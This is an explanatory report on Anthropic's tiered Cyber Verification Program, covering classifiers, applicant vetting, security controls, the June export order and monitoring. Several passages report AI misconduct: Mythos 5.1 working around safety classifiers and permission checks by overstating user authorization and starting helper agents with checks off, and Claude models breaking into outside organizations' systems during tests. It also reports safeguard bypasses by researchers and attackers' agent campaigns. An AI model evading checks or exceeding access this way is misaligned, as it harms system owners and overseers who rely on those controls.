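All these figures are for the default safeguards. They are a poor guide to Defense Access, where the classifiers are looser but the work looks more suspicious. An incident responder, for example, may spend all day showing Claude malicious code and asking how it works. The classifiers still block some permitted work under Defense Access, and the CyScenarioBench results don't show how often.

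### What remains without the classifiers

Anthropic describes the classifiers as one of several layers of protection, along with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Access controls apply before a user sends any request, and offline monitoring happens afterward. Without the classifiers, safety training is the main protection that can stop a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

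Opus 5.5's own resistance to misuse looks weak. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, both in Claude Code and in settings where it operated a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. The ranking alone doesn't show how often it refused, and that rate could still be high.

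Anthropic reported that in Claude Code tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. Training a model to refuse more can therefore block legitimate requests, as widening a classifier's margin can.

A model that readily helps suits a tiered program, because a model trained to avoid writing exploits tends to refuse vetted penetration testers as well as strangers. Classifiers are separate from the model, so Anthropic can loosen them for one customer and keep them strict for another. But a model that readily helps is also less likely to refuse an attacker when the classifiers miss the attack or Anthropic has deliberately relaxed them.

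Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify. This is an awkward weakness in a model for penetration testing, because a user can claim to have permission and the model usually can't check with the system's owner.

Mythos 5.1 also sometimes went beyond its permissions when Anthropic's own staff used it. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a few other cases, it started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

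An attack can reach the wrong target even if the user means no harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. The models had gone through safety training but were running without classifiers or monitoring.

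Red Team Access therefore relies much less on the classifiers and more on Anthropic's checks before granting access and its monitoring afterward. The checks have to establish who is using the model and whether that person can be trusted to attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it.

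## What must an applicant prove to be admitted?

Applicants for Defense Access must prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have some basic account security. Red Team Access also requires evidence that the team already does offensive work professionally, along with much stricter security. Anthropic reviews the applicant's identity and evidence, but takes the applicant's word for most of the security controls.

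### The application

Applicants sign in to Anthropic's Verification Portal with a paid Claude plan or a Claude Console account that has billing set up. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider first link their cloud account by running a command that proves they administer it.

The applicant then chooses to verify as an individual or as a business, a category that includes nonprofits, universities and government teams. Individuals can get only Defense Access. According to Anthropic's current help page, applicants cannot edit or cancel an application after submitting it. A red team leader who picks the wrong option may therefore have to wait for a refusal and reapply, which Anthropic allows after seven days.

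Only an owner or administrator can apply for an organization, and the approval covers only the account that applied. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account as two organizations, so each needs its own application.

Persona Identities, an outside company, runs the identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with their phone. Photocopies, scans, mobile driver's licenses and employee badges don't count. Someone who applies on behalf of an organization goes through the same check and also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Persona holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them.

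This check ties the application to a real person, but it doesn't show that the person works in security. When an organization applies, it covers only the person who submits the application. Administrators can add colleagues later without a new application, and Anthropic's instructions don't mention an identity check for them, so Anthropic depends on the employer to know who they are.

Next, applicants describe what they do and how they will use Claude. Under the first CVP, the relaxed safeguards covered only the uses in the application, according to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that an applicant at the company Fintable received on September 2. An applicant who mentioned bug bounties but not penetration tests would have had reason to worry that penetration tests weren't covered. The tiers now define the permitted work for everyone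 who holds them, so the exact wording of the application probably matters less than it did.

Applicants finish by formally declaring that their security controls are in place and accepting the program's terms. Those who want one of the two higher tiers also supply evidence.

The program asked for public evidence of an applicant's work even before it had tiers. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger and security researcher van de Meer (2026) described applying on September 26, ten days before the expansion, after Opus 5.5's classifiers interrupted a programming session in which van de Meer had not planned anything offensive. The application asked for an official photo ID, answers to a few questions about the work, and publicly verifiable proof of it. Van de Meer's proof included the blog and public profiles. Anthropic's Safeguards team then reviewed the application.

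In the post, van de Meer advises applicants to cite evidence that anyone can check. Anthropic now gives similar advice. It prefers links to public registries, certification directories and the websites of certificate issuers, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An applicant's own website works for some items, such as a description of a firm's services. The name on the evidence must match the name Anthropic is verifying.

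### What a red team has to show

Red Team Access lets people build working attacks, so Anthropic asks applicants to show that they already do this work professionally. The evidence it asks for depends on whether the applicant is a company red team, an established testing firm, a smaller firm or a government team. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

A company's in-house red team has to supply the most. It starts with proof that the company has a security program, for which any of these will do:

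- the section on cybersecurity in the company's most recent annual report
- an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that is still valid, or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which come from outside auditors who examine how a company protects information
- a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months
- for operators of critical infrastructure, a security obligation that applies to their sector

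The annual report is the easiest option for companies listed on US stock exchanges, because they generally have to include such a section in it. The company must also name the testing team and its leader, estimate the team's size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. To prove the team's experience, it provides offensive security certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or a redacted report of an internal test. Operators of critical infrastructure must also provide their listing in their sector's registry.

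Government red teams provide the same team details, confirmation of approval, and proof of experience, but they don't have to document a wider security program.

An established cybersecurity or penetration testing firm needs only one piece of evidence, in its own name. It can be a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw, or a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization that may assign CVE numbers. Full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, also qualifies. So does a testing accreditation such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme, or FedRAMP 3PAO status, which allows a firm to assess cloud services for the US government.

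These items differ a lot in strength as evidence. Accreditation bodies examine a firm before they approve it, whereas a firm might earn a CVE credit because one employee found one flaw in a minor open-source project. The credit shows that somebody at the firm found a real flaw and that it was reported, which is roughly the behavior Anthropic wants to support, but it is weak evidence of how the firm runs its tests.

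A smaller firm with none of these proofs can still qualify, but it needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- two or more testers who hold certifications in offensive security
- a statement of work or test report with the sensitive parts removed, or a reference from a client, dating from the past year

The certifications Anthropic accepts include OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester. They are evidence of skill; to earn the OSCP, for example, candidates must break into a set of machines in a timed exam. Criminals can have these skills too, so the requirements are more useful for keeping out impostors. Someone posing as a small testing firm would need a company that has existed for a year, two certified people and a plausible client, and each of these gives Anthropic a name to check.

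An applicant's evidence can't show that the owners of future targets will agree to a test. In-house and government teams have to confirm that they get permission each time, but Anthropic doesn't list that confirmation among the things testing firms should prepare. The tier still covers only authorized tests, and firms need a further approval before they use it for clients. A company that hires outside testers can't apply for them, so the testing firm must apply itself.

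For Specialized Access, an organization must show its authority to test systems of this kind. It must also list the activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access. A power company can't easily write that list unless it has a specific test in mind, which helps keep the tier small. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

### The security controls

A criminal who steals a penetration tester's login gets the relaxed safeguards without being vetted. Anthropic therefore requires the following controls, which are stricter at higher tiers. The requirements for Defense Access change on December 15, 2026.

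| Control | Defense Access until December 15 | Defense Access from December 15 | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days | Not allowed | Replaced at least every seven days; turned off in the Claude Console | Replaced at least every seven days; turned off in the Claude Console |
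| Accounts on the company's own domain | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Devices under the organization's control | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Outbound network controls | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
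| Managed devices with malware protection | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

**Phishing-resistant authentication.** Multi-factor authentication requires a user to log in with something in addition to a password, often a six-digit code from a phone. Attackers can get around such codes by sending an employee to a fake login page. The employee types in the password and the code, and the attackers enter both on the real site before the code expires.

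Phishing-resistant methods give the employee no code to type. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the employee logs in, the key signs a message that is valid only for the address of the site the browser is visiting, so attackers can't use a signature from a fake page on the real site. Passkeys, which can be stored on a phone or laptop, work the same way. According to Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, Google eliminated successful phishing of its employees by giving them physical keys. Cloudflare also noticed that its own login provider let users fall back to a weaker method. A company leaves the same loophole if it buys security keys but keeps text-message codes as a backup.

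An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its Anthropic account. Anyone who copies the key can use it from anywhere, without a password or a second factor. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code that they later publish, and malware on a developer's laptop can search for them. A key with no expiry date may still work years after people have forgotten about it, and some keys still work after their owner has left the job. Instead of its older workspace keys, Anthropic now recommends keys that belong to a particular person or program and stop working when the organization removes that person or program.

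Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage from a stolen key, but an attacker can still do a lot of harm in a week. Anthropic will therefore stop accepting keys for Defense Access on December 15. It recommends switching now to Workload Identity Federation, which it made generally available in June (Anthropic, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026).

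Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how the replacement works. A program obtains a signed statement of its identity from a service the company already uses, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's login system. It sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature against rules the company has set in the Claude Console. If they match, Anthropic returns a token, a pass that expires within minutes. The programmer therefore has no permanent secret to store or leak. An intruder who controls the company's machine could still request new tokens, but would lose access soon after the company shut them out.

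Anthropic doesn't appear to verify each user, and background checks and company-controlled devices partly make up for that. Outbound network controls restrict which outside addresses a machine can contact, which matters especially when an AI agent runs the test. If the agent can reach only the intended target, it is much harder for it to break into an outside organization's systems, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic investigated.

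### What Anthropic can check for itself

Anthropic's software enforces the rules on API keys. In the Claude Console, an approved tier takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to a workspace, which is a separate area with its own users and settings. It can't be the default workspace. Until December 15, a workspace with Defense Access can use only keys that expire within seven days. For the two higher tiers, the administrator must turn keys off. The Console marks settings that don't meet the requirements, and the workspace stays inactive until someone fixes them. The Console also counts the seats in the two higher tiers.

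Anthropic asks applicants for the higher tiers to attest only that they replace keys every seven days, but the rule for those tiers is stricter. The attestation may be meant for organizations that use Claude through cloud providers or other routes where the Console's settings don't apply.

Anthropic describes no similar verification of background checks, company devices or outbound network controls. Some of these would be difficult to verify from outside. For example, Anthropic can see which account sends a request, but not whether the company ran a background check on the person using it. A careless company could therefore declare controls that it does not apply in practice. The declaration still has some value because it makes the company's management responsible for the claim.

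Customers who joined the first CVP keep their old security requirements for older models and move to a tier for newer models without reapplying.

### How long a decision takes

In July, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within two business days. In October, with the tiers in place, it raised the target to seven. Applicants filled in one form, and Anthropic placed them in the highest tier that their information supported.

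By early December, applicants were choosing a tier and Anthropic had separate targets:

| Application | Target in December |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | None; longer than Red Team Access |
| Approval of a service or product for customers | About one week |

The target review time for defensive work is back to about what it was in July. People who want help with exploits are much worse off. The single level of access used to cover their work too, but now they wait more than two weeks and have to belong to an organization. The longer wait is reasonable if Anthropic uses it to check applicants' evidence, which is the main thing separating a real red team from a fake one. But Anthropic doesn't publish how long reviews actually take or how many applicants it turns down.

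While Anthropic reviews a request for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for. A red team can start confirming flaws within days while it waits for permission to build exploits. Customers on cloud platforms must wait about five more business days after approval to use Mythos models.

Applicants under the first CVP often got in quickly. In a newsletter from around May, AppSec Santa reported being approved three hours after being blocked, and Helton waited a few days. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, from July or earlier, a security researcher at a large company reported being "instantly verified" for the CVP. The same person had failed to get into OpenAI's equivalent program even though Persona had confirmed their identity, so proving identity is evidently not always enough.

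These reports are better evidence about the old program than the current one, because everyone in them applied when there was a single level of access and Anthropic didn't yet ask for accreditations or client references. People who got in within hours may also be more eager to write about it than people who waited for weeks. The best evidence on Red Team Access is Anthropic's admission that it is missing its target.

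### Example: an independent bug hunter

Suppose a bug hunter works alone on a Pro plan, and Claude's classifiers keep interrupting her when she tries to confirm that a flaw is real.

She signs in to the Verification Portal with her personal account, chooses individual verification, photographs her passport and takes a selfie. She writes in her work description that she takes part in public bug bounty programs and stays within their rules, and links to her profile on a bounty platform. Anthropic doesn't list public evidence as a requirement for Defense Access, but says that good evidence speeds up the review.

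The profile could cause a problem if it uses a pseudonym, as many bug hunters' profiles do, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the name on the passport. She could put her real name on the profile, or link to a CVE entry or vendor acknowledgment that names her. She should also check that the profile is public, because some platforms let users hide theirs.

Anthropic's instructions on security controls are written for organizations, but they don't exempt individuals. She should turn on multi-factor authentication before applying, preferably with a passkey or security key, given the December deadline. If she uses only Claude's apps and Claude Code through her Pro login, the end of API keys shouldn't affect her much. If her own scanning scripts use a key, she'll have to change them.

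She can expect an answer in about two days, and her access then turns on automatically. It covers her own research, but not paid work for clients or writing exploits. If she also has a day job in security, her access doesn't extend to her employer's account. An administrator would have to apply for that.

### Example: a five-person testing firm

Suppose five penetration testers run a small company. The company has no accreditation, and they have never published a flaw under its name. They want Claude's help breaking into clients' networks, with the clients' permission.

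If the firm is on a Team plan, it can get only Defense Access, so it must move to Claude Enterprise or the Claude Console before applying for Red Team Access. One of the five, as administrator, then verifies their own identity and enters the company's registration details.

Without a CVE credit or an accreditation, the firm has to meet all the requirements for smaller firms. Suppose it registered three years ago and describes its services on its website. If two of the five have the OSCP and a client lets the firm submit a redacted copy of last spring's test report, it has all the evidence it needs. If only one of them were certified, the firm would not meet the requirements, however experienced the others were.

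The security controls may take more work than the documents. Five people who use their own laptops and private email addresses would need company accounts, company-controlled devices, security keys or passkeys, background checks on one another and rules for outbound traffic. Their testing tools could no longer use API keys in the Console. A large bank probably has all of this already, while a small firm may have to buy it and set it up to qualify.

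The review currently takes at least two weeks. The firm gets Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies, but neither Defense Access nor Red Team Access alone allows it to work for clients. To do that, it must register its testing service as a managed service and explain how the service runs, who operates Claude and what clients receive. In October, Anthropic also asked applicants to confirm six security commitments. The firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accepts a further agreement, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic aims to decide on the registration in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before registering the service, it can't use Claude to break into a client's network for at least three weeks.

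The firm could also try for a CVE credit. Defense Access covers research that a company does on its own initiative and reports to the software's developer. The testers could look for a flaw in an open-source program, confirm it with Claude's help, and ask for the credit in the company's name. One recent credit would move the firm onto the list for established firms, where Anthropic sets no minimum age and requires no certificates. A CVE credit may be the most realistic way to gain admission for a company that registered six months ago, because it can't use the route for smaller firms.

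## Who can refuse or withdraw access, and on what grounds?

Anthropic decides who joins the Cyber Verification Program and can revoke their access. It reviews new applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In June 2026, the government showed that it could force Anthropic's strongest models offline for everyone, including vetted organizations.

### Grounds for refusal

When Anthropic opened the three tiers in October, its help page listed five factors that could keep an organization out. The program is for defense, so an organization that mainly does other work may not be eligible. A company that sells exploits to intelligence agencies could have all the certificates for Red Team Access and still be refused for this reason. Anthropic must also be able to confirm who an organization is and what it does.

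Anthropic also considers the applicant's environment, including local laws and regulations, the risk that someone diverts the model's capabilities to other uses, and the risk that someone compels access to them. For example, if a country's intelligence service can legally order local security firms to search for flaws on its behalf, Anthropic might refuse an honest and competent firm there because the firm could not turn down such an order. The October page did not name any countries.

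Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass capabilities on or repurpose them. An exploit a contractor writes to test an agency's network may work just as well against a foreign network. Government red teams can still apply for Red Team Access. It is less clear how Anthropic would treat a defense ministry's red team, which is a government team with a military customer.

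The last factor is the tier an organization applies for, since higher tiers have stricter requirements. Anthropic had rewritten the page and removed the list of factors by the time it added Mythos 5.2. The factors probably still apply. New applicants can work out from the current requirements that identity, type of work and tier matter, but they would have more trouble guessing that their country's laws or their customers might count against them.

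### Withdrawal and appeal

In October, Anthropic reserved the right to review, narrow or withdraw access. According to the current page, it may do so at any time, in its "sole discretion," if it sees activity that violates its policies. The new wording adds a formal limit by requiring a violation, but Anthropic writes the policies and judges whether a customer has broken them.

Serving customers through a service or product that Anthropic has not approved is the one specific violation the page gives as grounds for removal from the program. A testing firm could therefore lose its access for using Claude on a client's network without that approval, even if the client had agreed to the test and nothing went wrong.

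Refused applicants can apply again after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if their situation has changed or they have stronger evidence. The page describes no other appeal and does not specify whether a customer who loses access for a violation can reapply.

Reapplying helps a firm that sent a broken link or chose the wrong kind of verification, but does little for one that Anthropic turned down because of its country or customers, since those facts would be the same. Anthropic promises to email applicants its decision but does not promise to give reasons, so some may not know what to fix. Rejected applicants can still use the generally available models and any lower tier they received.

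### The government's part in Specialized Access

Anthropic says it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government." It does not say which agency takes part, what the agency looks for, or who has the final say if the two disagree. The government might only help confirm that an applicant has authority over a power grid, or it might have a veto.

There is a good case for consulting officials who know the critical systems that an applicant wants to test. But Anthropic says these applications take longer than those for Red Team Access because of the joint review. It describes no government role in reviewing applications for the two lower tiers.

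Glasswing's members skipped this review, but only for current models, so Anthropic could still require one before they receive a later model.

### The June export-control order

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

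The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, which presumably left Glasswing members with the older Mythos Preview.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

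If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this particular help from attackers. The government may still have had reason to worry about the method itself, which might have worked on more dangerous requests. Anthropic considered the method narrow and said it had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding and debugging. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to regain access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

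Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter quoted by 9to5Mac that it no longer needed an export license. As part of the settlement, Anthropic had agreed to find and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and develop procedures with officials for later releases. It also publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

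The episode showed that Anthropic's approval did not protect vetted defenders from losing access under a government order. The reported weakness was in the public model's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use. Some US members got their access back a few days before the public did.

The CVP's identity checks would only partly help Anthropic respond to a similar order today. A passport shows an applicant's nationality, but a driver's license usually doesn't, and administrators can add colleagues without a new application. Many verified teams would probably lose access again, at least until Anthropic or their employers could sort users by nationality.

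### Does the government now license AI models?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government certain models before public release, for a review of up to 30 days. The administration maintains that it licenses nothing, and the order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

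Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare. By October, the administration still had not released the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see its terms, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had made the case at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. The government forced Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks after promising a voluntary system. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request and waited for approval to release it widely. A developer that has watched this happen will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary"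 request.

Conner worries most that an administration could abuse secret rules by giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other, or by holding back a company it disliked. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had tried to designate the company a supply chain risk. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner asks Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

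The administration is right that the text of its order lets a developer release a model without permission. But the government can still use export controls despite the order's disclaimer, and Lutnick's letter implies that for a time in June Anthropic needed an actual export license for a model it had already released. Conner's broader claim depends on how companies behave under the threat of another such letter. OpenAI's decision supports that claim, though one case isn't enough to show that every developer now needs approval.

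Other critics objected more to the procedure than to the government having such a power. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the June directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts. Shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power in its June statement, under a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, on the grounds that it would bind later administrations too.

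### Access outside the United States

Foreign organizations have been part of the program since at least June 2, when Glasswing expanded abroad. SiliconANGLE reported that NATO and the EU's ENISA had access by then. That access would have been to Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 came out a week later.

The export-control order then split the members by nationality. On June 30, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. Its brief July 1 update announced that access was restored but did not mention partners abroad.

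The current published requirements include no citizenship rule, and foreign applicants can seek any tier. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and a testing firm can qualify through a British government accreditation scheme. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and internationally.

Applying for Specialized Access may be awkward for foreign organizations. A European grid operator would have to describe the tests it cannot carry out under Red Team Access, in an application that the US government helps to review. Some operators may not want to share such plans with another country's officials, even an ally's.

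Allies may also have to wait longer for new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security institute RUSI, points out that the June order envisions the US government previewing models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for which models count is classified. RUSI sees decisions about access moving out of open politics. Conner raises the possibility that the unpublished framework also restricts sharing with foreign governments, which could limit what Anthropic can offer public agencies abroad.

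### The November release pause

On November 30, Anthropic paused general release of its new frontier models, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Amodei separately announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's vetting or classifiers. The delay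 could grow if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect the availability of current models.

The release pause applies to general release, so its effect on verified access has to be inferred. Anthropic has never released a Mythos model to the general public, but since June it has launched each new one with a Fable version for everyone. It could now give the next Mythos model to CVP members and hold back the Fable version, much as it withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Membership would then be the only way for outsiders to use Anthropic's newest model.

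If the pause is mainly meant to improve the classifiers that block misuse, the case for making members wait differs by tier. Under Red Team Access, the classifiers blocked none of the 50 simulated attacks, so Anthropic already relies on vetting and monitoring there, and better classifiers might change little. Defense Access depends much more on the classifiers because its vetting is lighter. Anthropic might therefore give a new model to penetration testers before most defenders, which would be odd for a program built for defense.

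Anthropic might also keep the model from everyone outside the company. If the model were poorly aligned, vetting its users would not fix that. And if only CVP members could buy the model, criminals would have more reason to fake an application or steal a member's login.

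## How are approved teams monitored, and what could still go wrong?

Anthropic stores the exchanges between approved teams and Claude, searches them automatically for signs of misuse, and has employees review what the search flags. Some organizations are exempt from having their exchanges stored, so Anthropic sees much less of what they do over time. Even full monitoring can catch misuse too late, because much of it happens after Claude has answered. In 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, and Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests.

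### What Anthropic keeps and who reads it

When a tier blocks less, Anthropic relies more on detecting misuse afterward, so it requires everyone in the CVP to accept data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models, effective June 9. The CVP also requires retention for Opus and Sonnet, which some business customers can otherwise use without it.

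Anthropic needs the stored data because some misuse is hard to recognize in a single request. Each step of an espionage or extortion campaign may look like ordinary security work, and the classifiers can detect the pattern only by comparing many requests.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after the automated systems flag possible harm. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

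Reviewers probably find it harder to judge requests from CVP members than from ordinary customers. A request to break into a network stands out in an accountant's conversations but is routine for a red team. The reviewer has to determine whether the network's owner agreed to the test, which the conversation may not show. Anthropic's application instructions don't ask red teams to submit approval for each test. Anthropic also doesn't state how quickly reviewers look at a flag, which largely determines whether they can stop an attack or only investigate it afterward.

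### Customers whose data Anthropic does not keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their data. Many have zero-data-retention arrangements, which at first disqualified them from the CVP. They can now join if they have an exemption from the retention rule for Fable or Mythos models. The exemption covers every model in the program, but only for internal use.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption for Fable as temporary. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organizations, and others can ask to be considered. The Usage Policy and the real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including for misuse.

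Under the exemption, Anthropic can check each request as it arrives but can't go back to it later, so it can't compare requests over time. Anthropic itself argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that checking interactions separately and then discarding them is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

The lack of a stored record matters most in the higher tiers. An exempt red team there can use a model that builds attacks with little blocking, and Anthropic has no stored record to review. The record matters less under Defense Access, where the classifiers still stop most full attacks.

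Misuse could still come from exempt organizations, though Anthropic may regard this as unlikely because many of them are large, regulated companies. A large company can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Anthropic reported that some attempted misuse in the months before September involved credentials stolen from business customers. Stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

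### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on September 1. Under EFS, customers can store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.

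According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), when the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case," a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the report and can load it into the software it already uses for other alerts. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

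| | Standard CVP terms | Zero-retention exemption | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Not stored by either | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| Automated checks across many requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who reviews flags | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Nobody can review stored conversations | The customer's staff |

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these were large, self-selected buyers whose views may not represent the whole market. EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

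EFS restores the comparison of requests over time but leaves human judgment to the customer. This works well when the customer is the victim, because a bank's own staff can quickly find out whether an employee really was working at 3 a.m. and may already have clearance to read the confidential material involved. But if the company's management is behind the misuse, the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't mention any duty for customers to report confirmed misuse to Anthropic.

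Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. The CVP's help page still describes it as coming to eligible members once it is generally available.

The timing matters most to customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. When Bedrock customers turn on retention, the data stays with Amazon, and Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. The Cyber Verification Program requires that review by default, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption.

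Oddly, Bedrock customers whose data nobody stores can join, while those willing to have their data stored can't. The rule makes sense if Anthropic trusts exempt organizations more than others, though it hasn't given that as the reason. Anthropic plans to let Bedrock customers in the EFS program apply once EFS is available. The beta already covers Bedrock, with Amazon running the safeguards, so the restriction may not last much longer.

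### Limits inside the organization

An approved company can limit looser safeguards to certain workspaces or groups. In the Claude Console, a tier covers only API traffic from the workspaces an administrator assigns it to, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator attaches the tier to a custom role and chooses which groups get that role. The built-in roles don't include CVP access.

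Suppose a bank has 40 penetration testers among 20,000 employees. If it gives Red Team Access only to their workspace, a criminal who steals a branch manager's login still faces the ordinary safeguards. The seat caps on the two higher tiers limit how many people a careless administrator can give the riskiest permissions to.

Anthropic advises organizations to treat each tier like any other privileged access, with its own workspace, role or cloud account. Employees who do no security work should not get access, though a company on a Team plan can't exclude them. In October, approval on several cloud platforms applied to every workspace in the linked account. Administrators on those platforms now turn a tier on for each linked account, so a company that wants to separate its testers may need to give them their own cloud account.

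### If an approved user misuses the access

Anthropic's help pages for the CVP don't mention any case of an approved user attacking someone. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since Anthropic doesn't appear to be obliged to publish such cases and the three tiers are only two months old.

Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers used an AI agent in an operation against roughly 50 organizations. The agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Pogorelec does not connect the operation to the CVP, but the case shows why Anthropic wants to compare sessions.

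Vetting is meant to keep such people out, and monitoring is meant to catch those who get in or change their behavior later. The risk of losing a tool the whole team relies on should also encourage companies to supervise their testers.

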